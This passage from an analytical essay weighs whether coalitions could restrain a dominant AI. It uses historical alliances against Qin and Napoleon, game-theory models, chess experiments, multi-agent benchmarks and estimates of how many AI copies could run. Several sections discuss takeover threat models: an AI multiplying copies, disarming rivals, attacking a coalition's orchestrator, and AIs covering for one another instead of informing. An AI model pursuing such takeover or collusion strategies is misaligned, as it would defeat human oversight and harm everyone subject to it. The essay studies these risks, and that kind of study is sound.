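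One reason these coalitions fail is free riding. Suppose ten states can each spend 2 to oppose a leader whose defeat is worth 10 to every one of them, and each state that joins raises the chance of victory by ten percentage points. Joining adds only 1 to a state's own expected gain and costs it 2, so it stays out. If all ten reason this way, the leader wins, although every state would have been 8 better off if they had all joined. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter wants to join if he trusts the others to do the same, but here a state does better by staying out even if it trusts the others to join.

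States also recognise the threat late. Kaufman and colleagues point out that several powers may be seeking dominance at once, so an alliance against one can help another. A distant state may worry more about a weaker neighbour than about the strongest power, and may hope that states nearer the danger will deal with it. The strongest power can encourage these hopes by offering some states rewards for staying neutral or joining it.

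New powers entering from Europe's edges, notably Russia and the United States, helped maintain its balance of power by adding their strength against whichever state was trying to dominate the centre. New AI developers could similarly strengthen a coalition of AIs, but a developer that entered late in a growth race would probably be too small to matter.

### How Qin defeated its rivals one at a time

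All three problems contributed to the rise of Qin, which united China in 221 BC. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) shows that the Chinese states had behaved much as Waltz would expect for the previous three centuries. Five of them had tried to dominate the others, and hostile alliances, internal quarrels or the burden of expansion had stopped each one.

In 356 BC Qin, until then one of the weaker great powers, began a series of reforms. It conscripted its men, taxed most of what its people produced above subsistence and built an administration that reached individual households. Before the reforms Qin had started 7% of the wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 (54%) and won 47 of those it started.

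Qin's rivals knew about balancing and had a name for it, *hezong*, but they responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances. Three of the eight defeated Qin, a much better record than the rivals had in wars that Qin started, though they may have allied mainly when they already had a good chance of winning. None of the defeats was serious enough to stop Qin.

The six states that Qin was threatening used much of their strength fighting one another, and 27 of the 95 wars included attacks by some of the six on others. For decades it wasn't obvious that Qin was the greatest danger, because another state, Qi, was at least as strong. Qin encouraged an alliance against Qi, and the allies crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin was clearly the main threat only after that, when most of the states that might have resisted it were already badly weakened. Five years after Qi's defeat, Zhao, which could still have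 fought, agreed to a peace that left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu.

Qin also broke up alliances with false promises and bribes. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six *li*, because once the alliance had gone nobody could make it keep its promise. He attacked in fury and lost, while Qi looked on. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin, so Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance against Qin ever formed again.

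Hui doesn't think domination was inevitable. In her theory, a leader is most likely to succeed if it combines such tactics with reforms that make it stronger, as Qin did. A leader that relies on mercenaries and funds its wars through loans and the sale of public offices weakens itself and gives its opponents a better chance.

### Seven coalitions against France

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France are the best-known success of balancing, but most of the coalitions lost:

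| Coalition | Main members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, then Austria and Britain made peace |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after losing at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | France crushed Prussia, and Russia became a French ally |
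| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | France defeated Austria |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | Napoleon lost at Waterloo |

In the early wars the allies often fought at different times and places. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, cite the Italian campaign of 1796–97. Napoleon had 38,000 men against 52,000 from Piedmont and Austria. He forced Piedmont to surrender, then defeated the Austrians. Under the square law, 38,000 men would lose to 52,000 equally good soldiers who fought together, but would narrowly beat two armies of 26,000 one after the other.

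Napoleon also used territory to keep states out of coalitions against him. In 1805 Prussia was close to joining the Third Coalition, but after Austerlitz it instead accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, from Napoleon. The next year he offered Hanover back to Britain, and Prussia went to war. By then Austria had already made peace, and Napoleon destroyed most of the Prussian army before the Russians could arrive.

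The sixth coalition faced a weakened Napoleon, who had lost most of an enormous army in Russia in 1812. Its members had also learned from their defeats. They agreed to retreat when Napoleon was in command and attack his marshals instead, until they could bring their armies together against him at Leipzig. Britain supplied money. In March 1814 the four main allies each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make the kind of separate peace that had broken up most of the earlier coalitions.

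The allies won only two of their seven attempts against Napoleon, but they could survive defeat. Napoleon took land and money from Austria and Prussia but left them with governments and armies, so they were able to fight him again. Qin, by contrast, annexed the states it defeated. A coalition against AI could learn from its defeats only if the AI left its rivals able to fight again, as Napoleon did. An AI that wanted lasting control would have strong reason to disarm them after the first attempt.

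### Park and Tegmark's model of disunity

Park and Tegmark use a mathematical model to explain why people who face a common threat fail to unite. One side in their model wants AI to assist human workers, and the other, which includes AI companies, wants AI to replace them. The workers' side consists of m equal parts and the replacement side of n, and the replacement side has s times the total strength. In each battle one part fights one part, with odds in proportion to their strengths, so the workers' side wins a battle with probability

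p = 1/(1 + k), where k = sm/n

To win the whole conflict, the workers' side has to get n battles ahead, while the replacement side has to get m ahead. Unless k = 1, the workers' overall chance is

q = (1 − kᵐ)/(1 − kᵐ⁺ⁿ)

If the replacement side is united and twice as strong as the workers' side, the workers' side has a 33% chance of winning when it is also united, 24% when it is in two parts and 10% when it is in five. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best choice against any sufficiently strong opponent.

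Uniting can be a mistake against a weaker opponent. If the replacement side is united but has only a quarter of the workers' strength, the workers' side wins 80% of the time when united and 86% when split into two parts, because a split side can survive losing the first battle. Park and Tegmark's advice to unite therefore depends on their assumption that the replacement side is much stronger, which they think is realistic given the money behind AI.

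The second half of the model is about whether people choose to unite. Each member has to pay a cost c now, and receives a benefit b in every future period if the workers' side wins. Someone who discounts the future at a rate r will agree if

(increase in q) × b/(eʳ − 1) > c

Park and Tegmark draw five predictions from this. Myopic members refuse because they give little weight to future benefits, and naive ones because they underestimate how much they have to lose. Collaborationists expect to gain from the other side's victory. Defeatists think they will lose whatever they do, and complacent members think they will win anyway, so neither sees much point in making sacrifices for unity.

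For example, someone who values victory at 100 units should sacrifice up to about 9.5 units for unity if it raises the chance of victory from 24% to 33%. A defeatist who wrongly believes that the opponent is 100 times as strong expects unity to raise the chance from about 0.5% to 1%, and will give up only 0.5 units.

The model probably makes coalitions look easier than they are. In it, a united movement forms only if every member agrees to contribute, so nobody can refuse and still benefit from the others' unity. This rules out free riding, one of the main reasons real coalitions fail.

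Park and Tegmark's evidence consists of chosen examples, so it illustrates the predictions more than it tests them. They quote AI executives whose statements could encourage defeatism or complacency, and describe how Hollywood writers won protection against AI in 2023 after a long strike. They also use the First Balkan War of 1912–13, in which the Ottoman Empire split its armies into groups and lost to Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia, as a warning against dividing one's forces. The war is better evidence for coalitions than they suggest, because a league of small states defeated an empire. The winners were soon fighting one another over the land they had taken.

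### Paying AIs to watch one another

David Brin's proposal would deal with free riding by rewarding AIs for policing their rivals. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an article for *Wired*, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating, so he advises, "Sic them on each other." In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) writes that this would require the most powerful AIs to be separate individuals, so that they could be rivals. Those that exposed a rival's faults would earn rewards such as memory and processing power. Those that grew large and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which would keep the competition fair.

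The reward gives free riders a reason to join. In the example of the ten states, each lost 1 by joining, so any reward above 1 for taking part would bring them all in. Regular splitting would also help stop any AI from building the kind of lead that wins a growth race.

However, someone has to provide the rewards and make the large AIs split. Brin agrees that competition needs rules and referees, and expects some AIs to try to cheat. Part of his answer is that people will eventually have to trust their AI "children" to improve the system. But a coalition would most need to restrain an AI that is already strong enough to ignore the referee, so the scheme would have to be working before any AI got that far ahead.

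The AIs might also stop competing. In 2026 Brin wrote that they would easily understand the idea of dividing into independent units but might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. The rewards for informing are too small if two AIs can gain more by covering for each other.

The idea of powerful minds holding one another to account is older than Brin's version. A post from the Foresight Institute credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an early and influential account of it. The post also mentions the writer Michael Anissimov's objection that Brin's proposal is somewhat anthropomorphic. An AI may not want to join a human system of accountability, however fair it is. The rewards Brin proposes partly answer this objection, since memory and processing power are useful for almost any goal, but they work only while people control the supply.

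## Experiments with crowds in chess and teams of AI agents

Historians can only guess how a failed coalition would have done with better organisation, because no two wars happen under the same conditions. Games and computer tests have fixed rules, so the effect of organisation is easier to see. Large crowds have lost to one world-class chess player and drawn with another. Chess engines can beat grandmasters even when they start with fewer pieces, and teams of AI agents do much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others.

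### Two chess games against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played an online game against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Anyone could vote, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Each turn took two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, four young analysts had 12 to recommend replies, the voters had 18, and the organisers took 6 to check the votes. Kasparov won after four months.

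Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game on Chess.com in 2025. It lasted six and a half weeks and ended in a draw (Michigan Public, 2025).

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 50,000 | More than 143,000 |
| How the World chose | Most votes | Most votes |
| Time per move | 12 hours for Kasparov, 36 for the World | 24 hours for each side |
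| Expert help | Four analysts, a commentator and outside grandmasters | Five coaches |
| Length | 62 moves | 32 moves |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

Both champions had the small advantage of playing White and moving first, so a draw was a very good result for the crowd. But two games are far too few to show that a larger crowd plays better, and the conditions differed. Carlsen's game used freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so players can't rely on memorised openings. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) notes that nobody had used this format in such a match before. Kasparov had an unusual advantage because he read the World's online forum during the game and kept track of its plans.

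The crowd's organisation probably mattered more than its size. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of online voters. The organisers of Kasparov's 1999 game added analysts and a slow timetable to avoid another one-sided game. Kasparov later said that he spent more time analysing this game than any other.

### What voting adds and what it loses

Suppose a position has one good move and one bad move, and each voter has a 55% chance of choosing the good one. If the voters decide independently, their random mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority of 1,001 will almost always be wrong, because voting reinforces mistakes that voters tend to share.

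The World nearly made a shared mistake early in its game with Carlsen. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on move five, 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it finished only 700 votes behind the move that won the vote. Carlsen said that after the opening the World "didn't give me a single chance".

Most members of the crowd did not vote on most moves. The World cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, an average of about 16,000 per move, or 11% of the 143,000 participants. A coalition's nominal size can be a poor guide to how many of its members are active at any one time, even when participating takes only a few minutes.

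A crowd also has to avoid serious mistakes for a whole game. If it has a 99% chance of avoiding one on each move, it has a 72% chance of getting through 32 moves without one and a 55% chance of getting through 60. The World made its decisive mistake against Kasparov on move 54. Later computer analysis showed that the position had been a draw until then.

Irina Krush, the 15-year-old analyst who made that mistake, had done the most to make the World a strong team. She collected the forum's suggestions into an analysis tree, a record of possible moves and the best replies to them. The tree saved people from repeating one another's work and helped persuade voters. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The World chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including once when the other three analysts had all preferred a different move.

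On move 54 Krush recommended a pawn advance that lost by force. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four analysts, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw, but the World followed Krush. By then the game was effectively a match between Kasparov and Krush, a teenager with a great many people doing research for her, rather than a vote among thousands. Such an arrangement can use its members' knowledge much better than a simple vote, but it exposes the whole group to one person's mistakes.

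Members of a team with a common goal can still disagree about what they want. In the 1999 game, some voters who thought the position was hopeless stuffed the ballot with votes for a deliberate blunder, and the organisers threw out the result. When the World could force a draw with Carlsen, players in the chat disagreed about whether to take it. The Independent quotes one who wanted to keep playing for the experience, even at the risk of losing. In a coalition against a powerful AI, members would have much more to gain or lose by breaking with the group, and the AI might read their discussions, as Kasparov read those of his opponents in 1999.

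### Chess with missing pieces

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the game tests how well skill can make up for missing resources. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has versions for odds games on the website Lichess. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that these versions had played more than a million games by December 2025.

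Chess players usually value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, which gives each side 39 points at the start. Measured this way, Leela's handicaps and results look like this:

| Leela starts without | Leela's material as a share of its opponent's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 92% | Hikaru Nakamura scored 2 out of 16 |
| A rook | 87% | Nakamura scored 4.5 out of 14 |
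| A queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 83% | Strong grandmasters failed a 30-game challenge |
| A queen | 77% | Players need to be close to international master strength to break even |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players at fast chess. In his match at knight odds, each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, Larry Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. This was still much better than the 4% that members of the world's top 50 had scored in 80 earlier games, none of which they won.

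The rook match was closer. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, and that he also drew a match at queen odds at an even faster time limit. Under the Elo formula, the score of 2 out of 16 in the knight match corresponds to a rating about 340 points below Leela's, and the 4.5 out of 14 in the rook match to one about 130 points below. Giving up a rook instead of a knight therefore seems to have lowered Leela's performance by about 200 points, though the samples are small. Leela also had faster hardware for the rook match, so the true drop was probably larger.

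The challenge in the third row offered $300 to the first qualified player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman writes that Leela won some games through simple tactics and others by exploiting a series of small errors.

Leela has improved quickly at playing with piece odds. When the project introduced its rook-odds version, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that it would play rapid games at the level of a person rated 2300 to 2500, just below the usual standard for a grandmaster. By December 2025 it was beating grandmasters in rapid games by significant margins. That month the queen-odds version got a larger neural network. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* estimates that this made it about 50 Elo points stronger against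 other programs. A gain of 50 points would raise an even score to about 57%.

Leela wins these odds games by making positions difficult for its opponent, rather than by playing the moves that would ordinarily be best. It may even give up extra pawns to do this. An engine that calculates on the assumption of perfect replies rates all its moves as losing, and may defend passively until it loses. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and keeping tension is more important in odds chess.

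This strategy depends on the opponent's mistakes. A player with an extra queen has an easily winning position, and would win nearly every game with the help of an ordinary chess engine. The odds results therefore support the takeover argument most strongly when people face an AI alone and with little time to think. The same results suggest that people could win if they had more resources and AI systems that were weaker than their opponent but good enough to prevent serious mistakes.

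### How far chess resembles an open-ended conflict

The handicaps are also tiny compared with those in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied. Even at queen odds, the opponent starts with only 1.3 times as much material as Leela, whereas the stronger side in each of those wars had at least ten times its opponent's power. No chess engine with a tenth of its opponent's pieces could beat a competent player who took a little care.

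But chess also limits what skill can achieve. Both sides can see the whole board, and neither can invent a weapon, hide an army, persuade enemy pieces to switch sides or recruit allies as Cortés did in Mexico. A highly capable AI might overcome a far greater disadvantage in a world where it could copy itself, earn money and recruit people.

Chess also favours the engine more than an open-ended conflict would favour an AI. The engine is programmed with the exact rules and has trained on a huge number of games, and its opponent has to answer one move at a time. A grandmaster who is losing to Leela can't switch off the computer, call for more pieces or change the rules. People in an open-ended conflict might do all of these, and an AI would have no previous wars against humanity to learn from.

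### Teams of AI agents against a single agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

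The teams had four designs:

- In an **independent** team, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
- In a **centralised** team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, then checks and combines the results.
- In a **decentralised** team, three agents debate and try to agree.
- In a **hybrid** team, an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send messages to one another.

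Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). But the teams also took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, which the paper describes as extra token use. If the teams' messages were not counted in that budget, the comparison favoured the teams, and some of their gains may have come from the extra computing.

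These are the average shares of tasks that the single agents and two kinds of team completed:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | 17% | 28% |

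Financial analysis suited teams because its parts did not depend on one another. One agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at business operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and often ran out of steps before it had looked at enough sources.

The planning tasks involved making objects in the video game *Minecraft*, where each step depended on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent checked the recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could do both at once. Only the third agent did the crafting. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

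Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents at office work (66% against 63%) and web research (35% against 32%). Across all the tasks and designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Large gains on one kind of task cancel out large losses on another, so this average is little help in choosing between a team and a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams rarely help once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks, because a good agent leaves less to improve and coordination still takes effort. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is less clear. Their results come from only six sets of tasks, so they had to correct for similarities among results from the same set. After that correction, teams still do better on tasks where single agents do better (p = 0.004). But the term that measures whether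 extra agents help less on such tasks has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Office work is also an exception, because decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already completed 63% of the tasks.

### How errors spread and what coordination costs

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are measures of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed to complete tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

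Teams that checked their work through an orchestrator or a debate reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, while independent teams made slightly more errors than a single agent. Much like Krush's analysis tree, the orchestrator combined what separate contributors had found and discarded what did not work. More communication could also cause failures such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

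Coordination became expensive quickly as teams grew. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns, T, that a system with n agents took:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, whereas a single agent took about seven. If ten agents shared a budget of 4,800 tokens, they would have about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence, compared with about 670 for a single agent. The formula is based mostly on teams of three or four, so its prediction for ten is uncertain, but it shows why adding agents without adding resources can make a team worse.

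A smaller test with up to nine agents also found a limit to the benefit of adding more. Performance peaked at seven agents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five agents, and decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size than with Flash.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in the token use of agent teams that build web applications. Its title refers to a book by the engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight and rose in larger teams, while total token use kept rising as teams grew. The team size with the lowest token use per agent did not necessarily produce the best applications.

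### Whether newer models change the results

The strongest models in the main comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer ones on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Teams still helped, and the two Gemini models gained much more from them than the earlier models had on the same task. Centralised and decentralised teams again worked best. The study's equation for choosing a design had picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases from the original experiments, but this time it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models.

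Companies have since released much more capable models, so the exact percentages are out of date. A stronger agent may now do most of these tasks alone, so a team would add little. But people will also give such agents harder and longer projects, on which a single agent may again fail more than half the time. The difference between work that can be split and work that must be done in sequence will probably outlast any particular threshold, because it comes from the tasks as well as the models.

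Each design attempted only 20 software problems and 20 command-line problems per model, so a single result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The small differences between designs on these tasks are therefore much less reliable than the large ones in financial analysis and planning.

### The case for diverse teams

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major intellectual breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent system. They think AI companies, benchmarks and safety researchers all concentrate too much on single models.

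The argument for diverse groups comes from the history and theory of science. A diverse group explores more possible solutions, and one member can often make progress where another is stuck. The group is also less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. For decades most researchers thought that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but a few kept working on the idea that bacteria were responsible, and they turned out to be right. A group can also include both cautious members who protect its accuracy and bold ones who try unlikely ideas, while one researcher would find it hard to fill both roles.

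Singer and Garzino Demo describe several ways to make AI agents differ. The easiest is to add randomness to their answers. Developers can also tell copies of one model to approach a problem from different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's. The deepest differences come from different training data or different kinds of model, because such agents are less likely to share blind spots. Using these agents addresses correlated failure in Calcagni's game of theft. Singer and Garzino Demo don't think it is enough for a model to criticise its own answer, since the critic will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge.

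A theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page shows that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The theorem has demanding conditions. Whenever the group has a solution that is not the best one, at least one member must be able to improve it, and everyone must recognise the improvement. Suppose three agents each have an independent 40% chance of solving a problem. A team that can recognise a correct answer will succeed 78% of the time, because it needs only one agent to find it. A team that needs at least two agents to be right will succeed only 35% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

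This helps explain why independent teams did so badly in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The teams produced several attempts but had no way to choose among them. Singer and Garzino Demo want separate groups of agents to pursue different ideas, so their proposal would need good reviewers as well as good explorers. Their plan includes reviewers, replication and funding agencies, but they have not tested it.

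It is harder to defend their claim that AI teams can avoid most of the friction in human teams and that the remaining computational costs are often negligible. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised and decentralised teams took more than three times as many turns as a single agent, and all the teams did much worse than a single agent on planning tasks. Even if AI agents avoid resentment, they still have to explain to one another what they have learned, and they lose information when they summarise it.

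Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in teams doing web research. The mixed centralised teams had a task completion rate 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members. A team of two GPT-5 agents and one much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 56%, compared with 50% for an all-GPT-5 team. Centralised teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong agents than with a strong orchestrator and weak agents, which suggests that a strong orchestrator can't easily make up for weak agents.

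These results are some evidence against the idea that variety helps in itself, but they are not a strong test of Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal. All but one of the mixed teams combined larger and smaller models from the same company, which probably share many blind spots. The tasks also had known answers, whereas the proposal is mainly about making new discoveries. The large gains in financial analysis came from teams of identical models, so dividing the work can help even without diversity. It is still unknown whether very different models would do better.

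### Solving a task and defeating an opponent

Unlike a financial question, an opponent would change its behavior as a team of agents got close to succeeding. If a coalition relied on an orchestrator, its enemy could attack the orchestrator first. It could also send false messages or overload the group with requests. A team that takes 28 turns to do what a single agent does in seven may still get a better answer, but it might lose to a fast opponent before it finished.

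The agents in these experiments also had one owner and no reason to defect, so the results are more relevant to an AI force following a single plan than to a coalition of rival companies and states.

The World games involved an opponent, and the odds games involved both an opponent and unequal resources, but the crowd that drew with Carlsen would have lost nothing if it had been defeated. A better test of the coalition argument would pit several weaker AI systems with different owners against a stronger one in a contest where they could lose resources, make private deals and change sides. It would also have to let the stronger system attack before the others had agreed on a plan.

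## Whether AI systems meet the conditions of the historical cases

An AI force would have some of the advantages that helped small forces win in the past, especially the freedom to choose when to attack, but at first it would depend on its opponents' computers and electricity. A coalition against one dominant AI would have greater numbers but its members would mistrust each other, as in the alliances against Napoleon. Unlike Napoleon, the AI could add to its forces by copying itself.

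The table compares both AI conflicts with four historical cases on the five questions set out at the beginning. The answers for AI are partly guesswork, since neither conflict has happened.

| Conflict | Numbers | Strength of each unit | Coordination | Choice of time and place | Winning means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals against an elephant | Probably several hunters against one animal | Each hunter far weaker | Hunters could plan together | Hunters | One kill |
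| Raiders against a lone galleon | One to three ships against one | Raiders usually better armed | Good within a small crew | Raiders | Taking the cargo |
| Spaniards and allies against the Aztecs, 1521 | Roughly equal | Spaniards better armed, most allies not | Good enough, despite different aims | Attackers | Ruling Mexico |
| Sixth Coalition against Napoleon | Coalition larger | Similar soldiers, but Napoleon the better general | A joint plan and British money | Mostly the coalition | Removing Napoleon |
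| AIs against humanity | Few at first, possibly millions of copies | Better at some work, incapable of other work | Probably good among copies, unknown among different AIs | AIs, if nobody notices them | Permanent control |
| Coalition against one dominant AI | More members, but perhaps fewer copies | Each member weaker | Mistrust and free riding | The AI, unless the coalition acts early | Keeping the AI restrained |

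The conquest of Mexico is the closest of these cases to an AI takeover, because the newcomers ended up ruling the country. Like Cortés, an AI might win allies, as Kokotajlo expects, but it could manage with fewer because it could copy itself.

### One agent or millions

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run as many copies as their computers have room for. The copies start with the same skills and tendencies, then learn different things as they work on different tasks. It makes sense to treat them as one large agent if they all follow one plan, but they are more like a population if they pursue separate tasks.

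An AI system can be counted as one program or as many running copies, which was not true of the elephants, galleons and empires in the historical cases. The choice greatly changes the odds. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 copies that are each as good as one opponent have a fighting strength of a million, whereas a single copy has a strength of one. An AI that looks like the smaller side when people count it as one program may therefore look like the larger side when they count its copies.

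The same computers can also run a few copies that think for a long time or many that think quickly. Suppose a copy needs four times as much computing to do work twice as good. The computing used by one slow copy can then run four quick ones, each half as good. Together, the quick copies have twice the slow copy's strength under the linear law (4 × ½) and eight times under the square law (16 × ½). Many quick copies are the better choice for work that can be split up, but they are useless for a problem that only the slow copy can solve.

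Returns on computing probably do diminish in roughly this way. Beren Millidge (2026) points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that developers have to keep doubling their training resources to get the same improvement each time.

Losing one copy does an AI very little harm, and a discovery by one copy can improve all the others if someone adds it to the model or the copies share it.

Because one AI model can run as many copies, a coalition's size is harder to judge. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, expects around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. If one of those models ran on 40% of the available computers, it would have more copies than any likely group of rivals, even though there would be 29 other models. The share of computing power that each side controls is therefore a better guide to its size than the number of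 models.

### How many copies could run

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known estimate of the number of AI copies. He wanted to show that enough AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people.

He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that somebody would train such an AI in about 2036 using 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The operations used in training could then run one copy for

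10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 317 million years. They could equally run 317 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 90 days, the computers used for it can do about 1.3 × 10²³ operations per second, which is enough to run 1.3 billion copies. But the developer would have to keep the computers or pay for them again, and it might not be able to if it had spent its whole budget on training.

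Karnofsky treated several hundred million AIs as a starting point, because they could earn money and rent more computers. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that this figure leaves out politics. Countries that feared a rival's AI would compete fiercely for chips, raw materials and territory, so the AI workforce might not grow undisturbed.

Even 317 million copies would face 16 times as many working-age people. To match them all, each copy would have to be 16 times as effective as a person under the linear law and about 250 times as effective under the square law. But most people would not be fighting, and Karnofsky expected the copies to multiply before they attacked.

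Training runs are still much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures. This is one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's number. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one of the largest models of 2026, but that is an outsider's guess. If each copy needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, the operations used to train Grok 4 could run about 160,000 copies for a year. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 700,000 people.

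More recent figures for the computation needed to run a model raise the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. It typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At those rates, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would do the work of between 400,000 and 25 million people for a year of 250 working days. This is only a rough guide, because it combines one company's training run with figures for running another company's model, and computers are usually less efficient at running models than at training them.

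Epoch AI based its calculation on OpenAI's computers instead of a training run. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, the model matches 80 million people. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens as it used on the software tasks, it matches 2.4 to 24 million.

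Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses a simpler conversion, counting half an hour on an H100 as an hour of expert work. On that basis, 480,000 chips running all day would do the work of about 2.9 million people, which is within Epoch AI's range.

These figures apply only to tasks the models can already do, so they don't estimate how many employees OpenAI could replace. But even a limited workforce could matter if it concentrated on one field. Seven million digital workers would be about one for every 700 people of working age, but about 700 for every employee of the leading AI companies, whose combined staff Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. An AI workforce could therefore far outnumber the people working in AI research while being tiny compared with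 humanity.

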